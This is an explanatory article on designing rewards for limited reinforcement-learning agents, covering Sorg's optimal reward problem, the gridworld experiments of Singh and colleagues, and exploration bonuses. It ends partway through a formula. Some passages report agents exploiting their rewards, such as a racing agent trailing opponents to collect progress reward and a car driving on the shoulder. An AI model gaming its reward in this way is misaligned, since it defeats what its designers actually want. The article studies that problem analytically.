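# Designing rewards to teach: how the choice of reward helps limited agents learn fast

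## Why give a learner a reward that differs from the real goal?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards instead of being told which action is right. It acts, receives a reward that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play Go, race simulated cars and answer questions in plain language. Agents often learn slowly when the designer rewards only the real goal, such as a won game or a correct answer, and sometimes too slowly to get anywhere in the time they have. The same agent can end up better at the real goal if the designer also rewards things that don't matter in themselves.

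### A learner on a grid

A learner (the agent together with its learning algorithm and its limits) starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid and has to reach the goal in the opposite corner. The cell it stands in is the *state*. In every state it has four *actions*, a step north, south, east or west, and a step into the outer wall leaves it where it was. The reward is 1 for the step that reaches the goal, which ends the run, and 0 for every other step. This task is a *Markov decision process*, which is described by its states, its actions, the chances of moving from one state to another, and its rewards, and in which what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

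A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. To compare policies one needs a single score for a whole run, and the usual one is the *discounted return*:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the shortest route across the floor takes eight steps and earns 0.9⁷, about 0.48, while a twenty-step route earns about 0.14. The *value function* gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. Under the best policy, the cells beside the goal have value 1, the cells one step further back 0.9, and the next 0.81. An *action value*, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. A learner with the right action values for the best policy would need no map, since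 it could take the highest-valued action in each cell.

Q-learning is a way of finding those numbers by experience. The learner keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, and after every step it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxᵦ Q(s′, b) ]

The learner took action a in state s, received r and landed in s′. The bracket is a new estimate of what that action was worth, equal to the reward plus the discounted value of the best-looking action b in the new state. The learning rate α sets how far the old entry moves towards the new estimate. Most of the time the learner takes the action with the highest entry, but with a small probability it picks one at random. This is *exploration*, and without it the learner might never discover that some neglected action is better. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) used this algorithm for their simulated animals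 in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*. As they note, its table converges on the correct values in the long run, but this can take a very long time.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The learner acts, observes the return, and makes actions that were followed by high returns more likely. A planning agent uses a model of the world to predict the consequences of its actions before it takes them, and its *planning depth* is the number of steps it looks ahead.

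### Why a reward at the goal alone is slow

The goal reward on the grid is *sparse*, because almost every step earns nothing, and *delayed*, because a good first step earns nothing until seven more have followed it. A Q-learner whose table starts at zero has no reason to prefer any of the four actions, so it wanders at random and takes about 107 steps on average to reach the far corner. When it arrives, only one entry in the table changes, from 0 to 0.1 if α is 0.1. On the next run, the entry one cell further back can rise to 0.009. If the learner walks straight to the goal each time, the information moves back one cell per run and reaches the starting corner last.

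A policy-gradient learner fares no better at first, because runs that miss the goal all score zero, so its updates don't favour one action over another. From most of the floor, the goal is more than three steps away, so an agent that plans only three steps ahead can't take it into account.

If the learner instead receives −1 for every step until it reaches the goal, the shortest route is still the best policy. But the Q-learner's estimated value for each action it tries now drops below zero, so untried actions look better, and it starts to search the floor systematically well before it has found the goal. Another option is to keep the reward of 1 at the goal, add 0.1 for each step that brings the learner nearer, and subtract 0.1 for each step away. The shortest route is best under this reward too, and an agent that looks only one step ahead can follow it.

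So two rewards can recommend exactly the same behaviour and differ enormously in how fast a learner picks it up. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Michigan, used an even simpler change, adding the same constant c to every reward. In a task that runs for a set time whatever the agent does, this cannot alter which behaviour is better. It does move the long-run values that a Q-learner is trying to estimate by c/(1 − γ), which for c = −0.05 and γ = 0.99 is a drop of 5. With a table that starts at zero, that changes what the agent tries early on, and Sorg reports a strong effect on performance. (On the grid, where arriving ends the run, the same trick can backfire. A bonus of 0.2 per step would make it better to wander for ever than to arrive.)

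The effect also appears in large systems. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) quotes the OpenAI team that trained agents to play the team video game Dota 2. Their reward was a weighted sum of many signals from the game, chosen by people who knew it well. When they rewarded an agent only for winning and penalised it only for losing, training was about ten times slower and stalled for a while in the middle. This is one team's experience with one game, and the two rewards may not have had the same best policy. Whether a sparse reward is too slow depends on the learner. Mathewson also describes the program that mastered Go, which learned from +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise, using deep networks and tree search.

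### One function, two jobs

Sorg introduces the problem with the example of chess. Suppose the designer, the person who chooses the reward, wants a program that wins as often as possible. Rewarding wins and punishing losses matches this goal exactly, but the feedback comes only once a game, so planning takes a lot of computation and learning is hard. Also rewarding the program for taking the opponent's queen might help, even though the designer cares only about winning.

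There are now two reward functions. The *objective reward* scores behaviour by what the designer wants, here wins. The learner trains on the *designed reward*, here wins plus queens. A program that always got the queen and then lost would do respectably on the designed reward but terribly on the objective reward.

As Sorg points out, designers normally use a single function both to evaluate the agent and to guide its learning algorithm. This is a convention that the algorithms don't require. Somebody builds the part of the system that computes the reward. In Mathewson's example of Cart Pole, a classic exercise in which a moving cart balances a pole, the reward is there because the programmers wrote it in. Designers already depart from the convention in small ways. They often train a Q-learner on discounted return and then judge it by the undiscounted total. Barto, Singh and Lewis make the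 same separation on purpose in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, where the discount factor is a setting of the agent and plays no part in its final score.

Sorg argues that designers have a reason to separate the two functions because real agents are bounded. A *bounded agent* cannot fully maximise its reward because it has too little time to learn, too shallow a planning depth, too little memory, or a poor model of the world. An agent without such limits would behave as well as possible if given the objective reward, and no other reward could do better, so the whole benefit of a designed reward comes from the limits. Every learner on the grid above is bounded, and so is any program that cannot search a chess game to its end.

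Sorg assumes that the designer knows the objective reward and deliberately gives the learner a different one. This sets aside the separate problem of working out what the objective reward should be. That problem arises when, for example, a designer rewards a self-driving car for arriving and punishes it for crashing, but doesn't think to penalize driving on the shoulder. The car may then drive there.

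A reward that helps an agent learn quickly can also lead it away from the real goal. In another account that Mathewson quotes, Sony's engineers trained an agent to race in the game Gran Turismo with a reward for progress around the track, which gave it quick feedback for driving fast and staying on the road. When an opponent ahead was fast enough, the agent learned to follow it and keep collecting progress reward without risking a collision. The engineers wanted the agent to win, so they added a reward for overtaking.

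Any designed reward therefore raises two questions. Which reward would make this particular learner good at the real goal soonest? And what could someone who saw only that reward infer about what the designer wants? For example, someone who saw the chess program's reward without an explanation would conclude that its designer values queens.

### Where the idea came from

Animal trainers met the problem of sparse reward before computer scientists did. If a trainer feeds a pigeon only after it bowls a ball down a miniature alley, the pigeon will never be fed. In 1943, the psychologist B. F. Skinner and two students solved this by operating the feeder by hand and rewarding successive approximations to the behaviour they wanted. *The World's First Look at Shaping* (Peterson, 2001) dates the first printed use of "shaping" to a 1951 article by Skinner, which explains how to teach a dog to hold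 its head high. The trainer picks a line on the wall, rewards the dog whenever its head goes above it, then moves to a higher line. Papers on reinforcement learning commonly trace shaping to Skinner's 1938 book, but according to Peterson the rats in that book learned from an apparatus, with no shaping by hand. Skinner kept raising the standard as the animal improved, whereas reward shaping in machine learning often means one fixed set of extra rewards.

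A second model came from evolution, where natural selection favors animals that leave more offspring, but hunger, thirst, fear or curiosity drives their behavior from hour to hour. Ackley and Littman (1991) used simulated evolution to produce the signals from which artificial creatures learned. Singh and colleagues count this as an early relative of their own work, but say that it evolved secondary reward, which normally comes from learning to predict a more basic reward, and that it had no general theory behind it.

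A third line of work came from economics. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, studied an agent with its own wants and an outsider who can only add incentives, as a schoolteacher does with gold stars or a shop does with discounts. The agent has a reward R(s) for each state, the outsider adds an incentive Δ(s), and the agent then plans for R + Δ. Incentives cannot be negative, and their expected discounted total must stay within a budget. Within these limits, the outsider looks for the incentives that lead to the behaviour it values most. This problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The proof shows that choosing which actions to reward on a fixed budget can amount to the knapsack problem of choosing which items to pack under a weight limit.

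The task becomes much easier when the outsider is a *teacher*, a designer who already knows a good policy (the *target policy*) and uses rewards to lead the learner to it. A given policy is best under exactly those rewards that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. In *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, Zhang and Parkes (2008) could therefore find the smallest sufficient incentive with a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation that computers solve efficiently.

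If the teacher does not know what the agent wants, it can guess the agent's reward function R and offer the incentive that would work if the guess were right. If the agent does not then follow the target policy, its behaviour rules out that guess and many others, and the teacher tries again. *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) gives conditions under which this search converges logarithmically.

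Policy teaching assumes that the agent is a competent planner that finds the best policy for R + Δ, whatever the incentives. Zhang and Parkes mention that a student may do badly because they lack the right techniques, not only because they lack motivation, but their model covers only motivation. Incentives in the model change what is worth doing, but they don't help an agent that can't work out how to do it.

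Singh and colleagues began studying that second kind of agent in 2009. They separated the reward that guides a simulated animal from the fitness used to score its life, and searched by computer for the reward that made a learning animal fittest. Sorg, whose thesis Singh and Lewis supervised, replaced evolution with a human designer and named the designer's task the optimal reward problem.

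## What is the optimal rewards problem, and can its answer reverse the designer's preferences?

The task that Sorg named fits on one line:

R* = arg max over R ∈ ℛ of E[ U(h) ], where h ~ M⟨G(R)⟩

M is the environment, for example the five-by-five floor with its walls. G is the learner, including its update rule, learning rate, exploration rate and initial table of zeros. The designer leaves one part of G open, the reward function, and G(R) is the learner that trains on R. When G(R) runs in M, it produces a history h, the full sequence of observations and actions. Chance affects each run, so the same learner can produce many different histories, and M⟨G(R)⟩ is their probability distribution. U is the designer's *objective return*, which combines the objective rewards from each step of a history, usually by adding or averaging them. E is the expected value over the distribution of histories.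 ℛ is the set of reward functions the designer is prepared to consider, and "arg max" selects the one with the highest expected objective return.

The designed reward R affects this score only through what the learner does. The score covers the learner's whole history, including its early mistakes, so a learner that finds the best policy just before its time runs out can score lower than one that settled early on a mediocre policy.

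Suppose the designer of the floor task wants as many arrivals at the goal as possible in 5,000 steps, with the learner returning to its starting corner after each one. Let ℛ contain just two rewards, one that gives 1 at the goal and another that gives −1 for every step before it. The designer runs the learner many times under each, counts the arrivals and keeps the reward with the higher average. The designer can do this without a theory of how the learner works, but won't find out why that reward did better.

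If the objective reward is in ℛ, the optimal reward is guaranteed to do at least as well as the objective reward, because the optimal reward has the highest expected score in ℛ. This holds for every learner, even one that discounts future rewards when the designer does not. But the gain may be zero, and the guarantee applies to true expected scores, which a designer can only estimate from a limited number of runs.

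Those estimates can be quite inaccurate. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) searched for rewards that help an agent solve small puzzle rooms, and scored each candidate by its average success rate over six training runs. One of the two search methods concentrated on candidates that resembled earlier high scorers. When Metoyer retested three finalists from that method with fresh random seeds, their scores fell by 0.10 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the scores of three finalists from a purely random search rose. The fall may have occurred because picking the highest of many noisy scores partly means picking the luckiest, but that doesn't explain the rise.

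### The version with fitness

The evolutionary version, which came first, uses a fitness function in place of the designer's return, and an animal may be born into any of a range of environments. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define the optimal reward as the one that gives the highest average fitness across those environments and the chance events within each life. Sorg points out that the two versions are equivalent, because one can describe a range of environments as a single environment that starts by choosing one of them at random.

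The evolutionary version contains two searches, one inside the other. Across many lives, evolution (or a computer in its place) searches for a good reward function. Within one life, the animal uses that reward to learn a value function for the place where it lives. The reward can therefore capture what is true in all the environments, and the animal has to learn the rest. Sorg recounts an argument by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels about the fear of snakes, which persists even after someone has explained that a particular snake is harmless. They argue that a built-in fear works better than individual judgement because people are poor at telling snakes apart and testing their judgement could kill them.

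### Thirst and closed boxes

Singh and colleagues tested the idea on simulated animals in a six-by-six grid, divided by barriers into four rooms connected by gaps. In the Hungry-Thirsty world, one corner always has food and another always has water, and these locations change only between lives. Eating ends the animal's hunger for one step and adds one point of fitness. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty animal cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step, so the animal has to keep going back to the water.

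The reward depended only on whether the animal was hungry and whether it was thirsty, so each reward function assigned a value between −1 and 1 to each of four combinations. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 such functions over lives of 75,000 steps, using the learning and exploration rates that suited each function best. As a baseline, they used the rewards that track fitness, with one value for steps on which the animal has just eaten and another for all other steps.

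Many rewards beat the best of these baselines throughout the animal's life. The best reward gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. After a meal it gave 0.5, or 1.0 in the rare case that thirst came back on the same step. Since the animal is hungry nearly all the time, the important difference is between −0.01 and −0.05, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every reward that beat the best baseline penalised thirst, and fitness peaked sharply at a penalty of 0.04.

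The rules of the world suggest why a thirst penalty helps. Under a reward that tracks fitness, the learner earns nothing for drinking until it has crossed the grid and eaten. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, by Booth, Knox and colleagues, later reused this world and put the walk between food and water at 5 to 16 steps, depending on the corners. The animal has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of not getting thirsty during the shortest walk and a 19% chance (0.9¹⁶) during the longest. Many useful drinks therefore lead to no meal, and the learner needs a lot of experience to connect drinking with eating. With a thirst penalty, drinking improves its reward at once. If the penalty is too large, the animal spends too much of its life avoiding thirst. Some of the rewards that Singh and colleagues tested kept it free of thirst far more often than the best-performing reward did, but it ate too little.

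In the Boxes world, the food is inside two boxes in two of the corners. A closed box always contains food. When the animal opens a box, it stays half-open for one step, and the animal must eat on that step or the food escapes. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. The reward could depend on hunger and on the state of both boxes, and Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions.

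The experiment had two conditions. In the constant condition, the boxes held food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the step condition, the animal lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000, so nothing it did in the first half could add to its fitness directly. The best reward for the step condition gave 0.5 or 0.3 after a meal, −0.05 for most hungry states and −0.01 for being hungry beside a half-open box. Opening a box therefore raised a hungry animal's reward slightly even when the box was empty. Animals with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening boxes, and when the food arrived they ate at close to their full rate from the start. Animals with the best fitness-tracking reward had to start learning at step 10,000 that boxes lead to food.

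The animals with the best reward ended up running back and forth between the boxes and eating from both, which on average is quicker than waiting about ten steps for one box to close. The others mostly stayed beside a single box. Even in the constant condition, where the boxes had food from the beginning, the best reward gave 0.1 or 0.2 for a half-open box.

An observer might call the box-opening play or curiosity, and Singh and colleagues argue that such motives differ from hunger only in how directly they serve fitness. But the animal didn't discover that practising on empty boxes was worthwhile. Its reward encouraged the practice because their search had scored each candidate reward over many complete lives, including the second halves, when the boxes contained food.

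### Fish or bait

A reward with added terms for thirst or box-opening still favours eating, which is the designer's goal. In Sorg's Fish-or-Bait world, the optimal reward can instead penalise what the designer values most.

The grid is again six by six, with barriers. There is an endless supply of worms in the top right corner and of fish in the bottom right corner. Besides moving, the learner can pick up a worm or eat. It can eat worms at the worm corner. To eat a fish, it has to pick up a worm, carry it uneaten around the barriers to the fish corner, and eat there. It needs a new worm for each fish. The objective reward is 0.04 for eating a worm, 1.0 for eating a fish and 0 for any other step. The designer adds these up until time runs out.

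A fish is worth 25 worms, and fishing earns more per step than staying at the worm corner, but it is much harder to learn. A beginner acts more or less at random, and one action in six is "eat", which uses up the worm anywhere on the way to the fish. The chance of carrying a worm for even six steps without eating it is (5/6)⁶, about one in three, and a random walk seldom leads straight to the fish. Under the objective reward, eating the worm also earns 0.04, which reinforces the mistake.

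Sorg used a Q-learner whose table started at zero, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99. It took a random action on one step in ten. Sorg solved the optimal rewards problem separately for each *horizon*, the number of steps before time runs out, from 1,000 to 50,000 in increments of 1,000. A candidate reward had three numbers: one for having just eaten a fish, one for having just eaten a worm, and one for neither. Each number could take 39 values between −1 and 1, giving 59,319 candidates.

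Adding a constant to every reward can by itself help a learner that starts from zeros, so Sorg allowed for this in the comparison. The rival rewards were 1.0 + c for a fish, 0.04 + c for a worm and c for anything else, with the best c for each horizon. All of these keep the designer's order of preference. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number would also keep the order, but if the learner's table starts at zero, this would scale every entry alike and change no decision. Sorg acknowledges that other rewards outside this family also preserve the order.

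At every horizon, the optimal reward earned the designer more than the best shifted objective reward, averaged over 200 runs. Its form changed twice as the horizon grew:

| Horizon (steps) | Optimal reward for a worm | Optimal reward for a fish | What the learner mostly eats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 12,000 | Slightly positive | Zero | Worms |
| 12,000 to 25,000 | Strongly positive | Strongly negative | Worms |
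| 26,000 and over | Strongly negative | Strongly positive | Fish |

A learner with fewer than 12,000 steps doesn't have time to learn to fish, so the reward for a fish hardly matters. With between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, it can learn to fish, but too late to benefit from it.

A rough calculation shows why the switch comes at 26,000. The learner needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. A worm-eater earns 0.04 per step almost from the beginning, or 1,040 by step 26,000. If a fisher earns nothing while it learns and catches up at step 26,000, it must earn about 1,040/14,000, or 0.074, per step once it can fish, which is roughly a fish every 13 or 14 steps. With a horizon of 20,000, it would have 8,000 steps left for fishing and would earn about 590, while a worm-eater would earn about 800. Learning to fish would therefore leave the designer worse off at that horizon, and a heavy penalty on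 fish prevents it.

From 26,000 steps onwards, the risk is that worms distract the learner from fish. The learner has to carry a worm as bait and has many chances to eat it on the way, but a heavy penalty for eating worms discourages it from eating the bait.

No value of c can have that effect, because under a shifted objective reward, the reward for a worm is always exactly 0.04 higher than for an empty step. The designer can only lower c until the reward for a worm drops just below zero. The learner will still prefer a worm to nothing in the long run, but early on, eating a worm looks worse than the actions whose entries are still zero, so the learner is less inclined to stay at the worm corner. Sorg found that the best c makes the worm reward negative only once the horizon reaches about 40,000 steps, which is also when the learner with the shifted objective reward starts to do better by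 fishing.

By the same arithmetic, a switch at 40,000 steps implies that this learner needs about 18,500 steps to learn to fish, compared with 12,000 under the optimal reward. At 0.074 per step, the difference of about 6,500 steps gives the optimal reward an advantage of about 480. Sorg reports a similar, roughly constant advantage of about 450 beyond 40,000 steps.

The switch also depends on the learner's exploration rate. Sorg found that the more the learner explores, the longer the horizon has to be before the optimal reward favours fish. Exploring means taking random actions, and a random action can make the learner eat the bait it is carrying. Even a learner that knows exactly what to do eats the bait this way on about 10% of six-step carries at an exploration rate of 0.1, and on about 41% at a rate of 0.5. At some horizons, two learners that differ only in exploration rate therefore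 need opposite rewards, though the designer and the world are the same. Someone who saw only the two rewards would conclude that they came from two designers with opposite preferences about fish.

### What such small worlds can show

Fish-or-Bait is a counterexample to the claim that the best reward to train on always ranks outcomes as the designer does. The world is tiny, but one counterexample is enough, and the small size let Sorg try a fine grid of combinations and tune the rival rewards too. At horizons up to 25,000, the optimal reward beats the best shifted objective reward by only a small margin, so penalizing fish, the oddest result of the experiment, brings one of its smallest gains. The large gain comes at longer horizons, where the optimal reward also ranks fish highest and differs from the designer's mainly in how it treats worms.

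The results also depend on the agents' short lives. Singh and colleagues say that in the Boxes world, a simple fitness reward would also lead to the fittest behaviour, given enough time, a stable environment and a learning method that converges. Both of their experiments limit the agent's time, as do Sorg's. Other experiments are needed to test whether a better reward can also make up for limits on planning or perception.

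The learner's score leaves out the computation used in exhaustive search. To find a reward that saves one learner 6,500 steps, Sorg tested tens of thousands of candidate rewards, with runs of up to 50,000 steps. A designer with enough computation to do this for a single task could just as well search for good behaviour directly. Searching for a reward makes more sense when many learners will use it in different environments, as in evolution, or when a faster search method is available. Singh and colleagues and Sorg used brute force because they wanted to know what good rewards look like, and they describe the best rewards they found as approximately optimal.

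Later studies have used the same method to answer different questions. In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) asked why people get used to good fortune and keep comparing it with something better. Their Q-learners received a weighted sum of three terms: the objective reward r, the reward minus what the learner expected from that action, and the reward minus a fixed aspiration level ρ. A nearly exhaustive search over the weights and ρ found that learners whose rewards depended on expectations and comparisons learned faster and collected more objective reward in a wide range of environments, although they were less happy by the study's measure.

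The comparison term r − ρ is Sorg's shift with c = −ρ. Dubey and colleagues say it helps by encouraging the learner to explore. When they set the aspiration level too high, or gave the learner many options of nearly equal value, the benefit disappeared and the learner stayed dissatisfied.

The best reward for one learner may not be the best for another. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards in a version of Hungry-Thirsty with 200-step episodes and ranked them by how much the learner ate. When they changed the Q-learner's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order). They also tried 107 rewards on two policy-gradient methods that use neural networks, and the plain objective reward did best with both. The thirst penalty of 0.04 is therefore specific to one kind of learner with one lifetime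 length.

A search of this kind can select only for the environments it includes, but there is some evidence that the rewards it finds can help in others. Metoyer searched on two puzzle rooms and then tried the selected reward in a third, with a neural-network policy-gradient learner. The average success rate over training was 0.46, compared with 0.004 for the task reward alone and 0.77 for a hand-made reward that singled out the right key and the right door. This was a single new task, and it resembled the old ones in that the agent had to fetch a key and open a door.

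The learners in all these worlds were also too limited to exploit their rewards fully, which can hide a danger in rewarding a means to an end. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) construct a three-state world where the agent must pass through a state with a slightly negative objective reward to reach one with a very high objective reward, and then wait a long time for another chance. If the designed reward gives even modest credit for the intermediate state, an agent that fully maximises it will stay there forever and earn as little objective reward as any agent can.

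## Which limits of a learner can a better reward make up for?

In Fish-or-Bait and the worlds of Singh and colleagues, the learners ran short of time. Sorg also studied learners that had plenty of time but couldn't look far enough ahead, couldn't remember where they had been, or relied on a wrong model of the world. More experience doesn't remove these limits, so it wasn't obvious that a different reward would help.

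### Four agents

The designer now chooses two things. One is the reward R, from the set ℛ. The other, θ, stands for everything else about the agent, such as its algorithm, planning depth and memory. J(R, θ) is the expected objective return of the resulting agent. The designer can afford only some designs, which make up the set Θ. The larger set Θ̄ contains every possible design, including those that no computer could run. With R_O for the objective reward, Sorg compares the best agent under four conditions:

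| | Objective reward | Best reward in ℛ |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded agent | max J(R_O, θ) over θ in Θ | max J(R, θ) over R in ℛ and θ in Θ |
| Unbounded agent | max J(R_O, θ) over θ in Θ̄ | max J(R, θ) over R in ℛ and θ in Θ̄ |

Each step to the right or down the table adds candidates to the search and removes none, because ℛ contains R_O and Θ̄ contains Θ, so the best score cannot fall. The bounded agent with the objective reward therefore has the lowest score in the table and the unbounded agent with the best reward has the highest, though either may be tied.

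The two unbounded agents always score the same. Whatever reward an agent uses, its behaviour can be described by a rule that gives the probability of each action after each possible history, and Θ̄ contains a design for every such rule. So if an agent with a designed reward scores 100, Θ̄ also contains an agent that receives the objective reward, behaves identically and scores 100.

A designed reward can therefore recover at most what the designer loses because of the agent's limits, and the inequalities don't guarantee that it recovers anything. As Sorg points out, an agent that is bad at maximising the objective reward will generally be bad at maximising other rewards too.

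The comparison builds on an older idea. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, start from the perfectly rational agent, which always takes the action with the highest expected utility. No real machine can do this in a complicated world, because working out the best action takes time. They propose looking for the best program that a given machine can run:

l* = arg max over l ∈ L_M of V(l, M, E)

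M is now the machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, E is the set of environments it may face, and V is the expected utility of running program l on M in those environments. Only a finite number of chess programs fit on a computer with eight megabytes of memory, so at least one of them has the highest expected tournament score. The utility function is the designer's, and the program need not contain it. Sorg's bounded agent with the best designed reward is a candidate for l*, but it can't do better than l* because it comes from a narrower set, the programs that pursue a reward.

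*On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines a bounded agent as one with a finite set of internal states, a starting state, a rule for updating its state after each action and observation, and a policy that depends only on that state. Every agent that anyone has built is bounded in this sense. Whether such a bound leaves the designer worse off depends on the task. In Sorg's first experiment, for example, looking eight steps ahead works as well as looking ahead forever.

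### Too little foresight

The world is a three-by-three grid. Each row is a corridor that connects to the others only at its left end. A worm lies at the right end of one corridor, and the learner can always see where it is. When the learner eats the worm, a new one appears at the right end of one of the other two corridors. The objective reward is 1 for eating a worm and 0 otherwise.

The learner counts how often each action has led from one state to another and uses these frequencies T̂ as its model. It then chooses the action with the highest value when it plans H steps ahead:

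Q_H(s, a) = Σ over s′ of T̂(s′ | s, a) [ R + γ maxᵦ Q_{H−1}(s′, b) ], with Q₀ = 0

The longest trip, between the ends of the top and bottom corridors, takes six moves. Eating is the seventh action, and the reward arrives one step later, so the learner needs a planning depth of 8 to take every worm into account. If the worm is out of range, all actions look equally good and the learner picks one at random.

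Sorg's designed rewards had two terms, one for eating and one for *inverse recency*. If the learner last took an action in the same state c steps ago, the second term for that action is 1 − 1/c, which is 0.5 after two steps and 0.95 after twenty. Even a short-sighted planner can find an action it hasn't tried lately, and taking these actions leads it through the corridors until the worm is within its planning range.

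Sorg searched for the best weights separately at each depth from 0 to 9, then ran each learner 200 times, for 200,000 steps each time. At depth 0 the reward made no difference, because a learner that doesn't plan acts at random whatever its reward. At depths 8 and 9 the objective reward already led to the best behaviour. (The shortest routes average 6⅓ steps per worm, or about 0.158 worms per step.) The designed reward helped at depths 1 to 7, and most near the middle of that range. In some cases it helped at least as much as two extra steps of lookahead. With five actions, a planner that searches every branch would have to examine 25 times as many branches to look two steps further.

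### Too little memory

In the second experiment, the learner has unlimited planning depth but observes only its own location, whether it is hungry and whether there is a worm in its cell. Remembering which corridors it had checked since its last meal would help it search, but it treats its current observation as a full description of the world.

| Agent | Worms per step | Steps per worm |
|---|---|---|
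| Learner with the objective reward | 0.0000086 | about 116,000 |
| Random actions | 0.0060 | 167 |
| Learner with the designed reward | 0.0745 | 13 |
| Unbounded agent | 0.1153 | 9 |

The learner with the objective reward eats fewer than two worms on average in 200,000 steps. Sorg reports that it gets stuck exploring the same place, probably because of how it builds its model. Until it finds a worm, it wanders at random. Suppose it then eats one at the end of the top corridor. Its model now predicts some chance of finding a worm each time it enters that cell. But the next worm is in a different corridor and stays there until the learner eats it. Each wasted visit lowers the estimated chance, to a half, a third, a quarter and so on, but never to zero. Since the learner has never found a worm anywhere else, it keeps returning to that cell, even though the worm can't be there. An agent that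 acts at random doesn't get stuck this way, because where it found a worm doesn't affect where it goes next.

The best designed reward gave inverse recency a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147. The recency term must be large enough to outweigh the model's false predictions as well as encourage the learner to search. A learner that steps in and out of one cell repeats the same actions every two steps and gets little reward from this term, so other corridors soon look better.

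Part of the improvement comes from memory that the designer put into the reward function. To compute inverse recency, the agent must store when it last took each action in each place. The unbounded agent does better because it records which corridors it has checked and uses that record to plan. The designed reward gives the bounded learner a cruder record of the same kind, which may be why the reward closes only part of the gap between the two agents.

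### A model that is wrong in places

The Dark Room world has worms in two corners on the right, with a two-cell dark room between them. The learner's location sensor gives the same reading in both dark cells but works perfectly outside the room. Moves fail one time in ten and send the learner in a random direction.

With the objective reward, the learner tries to take the shortcut through the room. It enters on one side, leaves on the same side and goes back in, because its model predicts a chance of coming out on the other side. It never learns to cross the room from inside.

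Sorg's solution was to penalise the learner for going where its model is poor. After each step, the learner compares what happened with the probability its model gave to that outcome and keeps a running average of the errors. The penalty grows with the square of this average. If a move succeeds nine times in ten and the model is right about this, the error is +0.1 on nine moves and −0.9 on the tenth, which averages to zero. Ordinary bad luck therefore adds little to the penalty in the long run. In the dark room, the outcome depends on the learner's cell, which its model leaves out, so the errors don't cancel in the same way.

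A new learner's model is poor everywhere, so the penalty alone could discourage it from exploring. Sorg therefore added a small bonus for actions the learner has seldom tried, and the bonus fades as the learner tries them. The best weights were 0.267 for eating, −0.963 for model error and 0.047 for the bonus. With this reward, the learner avoided the room and ate 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 under the objective reward and a maximum of 0.0903 for any agent that stays out of the room. An agent that could keep track of its position in the dark would probably go through the room and eat more, but Sorg didn't build one.

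The reward from the Dark Room also helped in a second world, where a fan blows the learner away from the worm. The learner's model assumes that the result of a move doesn't depend on where the worm is, so it keeps trying to push past the fan. The learner got 0.0335 worms per step with the objective reward, 0.0806 with a reward tuned for this world, and 0.0782 with the Dark Room reward. A reward aimed at a weakness of the learner can carry over to another map where the same weakness matters. The two worlds are small and similar, though, and Sorg calls the result preliminary.

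### Learning faster and ending up better

These experiments measure long-run performance, and Sorg deliberately ignored how quickly the learners reached it. In the hidden-food world, a learner given the objective reward would still be visiting the wrong cell after a million steps, so the designed reward leads to different behaviour rather than to the same behaviour sooner. In the Boxes world, by contrast, a simple fitness reward would eventually have been enough.

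The two kinds of gain need different rewards. If the learner lacks only experience, the extra reward can fade as the learner gains it. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a bonus that never fades may bias the trained policy away from the best one. But if the learner can never predict where the food will be, it has to search all its life, and the inverse-recency term keeps it doing so.

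The most common rewards that fade are *exploration bonuses*, which give the learner extra reward for trying unfamiliar things. *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2012) derives one from a specific limit on planning. The learner starts with a probability for each world it might be in and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. An ideal learner would also plan for how its beliefs will change, and would try an unfamiliar action if the information was worth the reward given up to get it. This usually takes far too much computation, because the number of possible beliefs is enormous. A simpler learner averages all the possible worlds into one and plans as if its beliefs will never change, so its plans give no value to information.

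The bonus gives it a reason to explore:

bonus(s, a) = β_R σ_R(s, a) + β_T √( Σ over s′ of σ²_T(s′ | s, a) )

Here σ_R is the standard deviation of the learner's belief about the average reward for action a in state s, and σ_T is the standard deviation of its belief about the probability of moving to s′. Both measure how unsure the learner is about the world, not how random the world is. For example, the learner gets a bonus for tossing a coin if it suspects the coin is biased, but not if it knows the coin is fair.

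The guarantee depends on Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can stray far from its mean. If the weights β_R and β_T are large enough, the learner's estimates with the bonus are, with high probability, at least as high as the true values. The learner then picks the action that looks best. If the estimate is about right, it performs almost as well as possible. If the estimate is much too high, the learner is heading for something it knows little about, and its uncertainty shrinks when it gets there. With probability at least 1 − 4δ, it therefore follows a policy within 4ε of the best one on all but

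O( [ Σ C(s, a) / (ε(1 − γ)²) ] · ln(1/δ) · ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))) )

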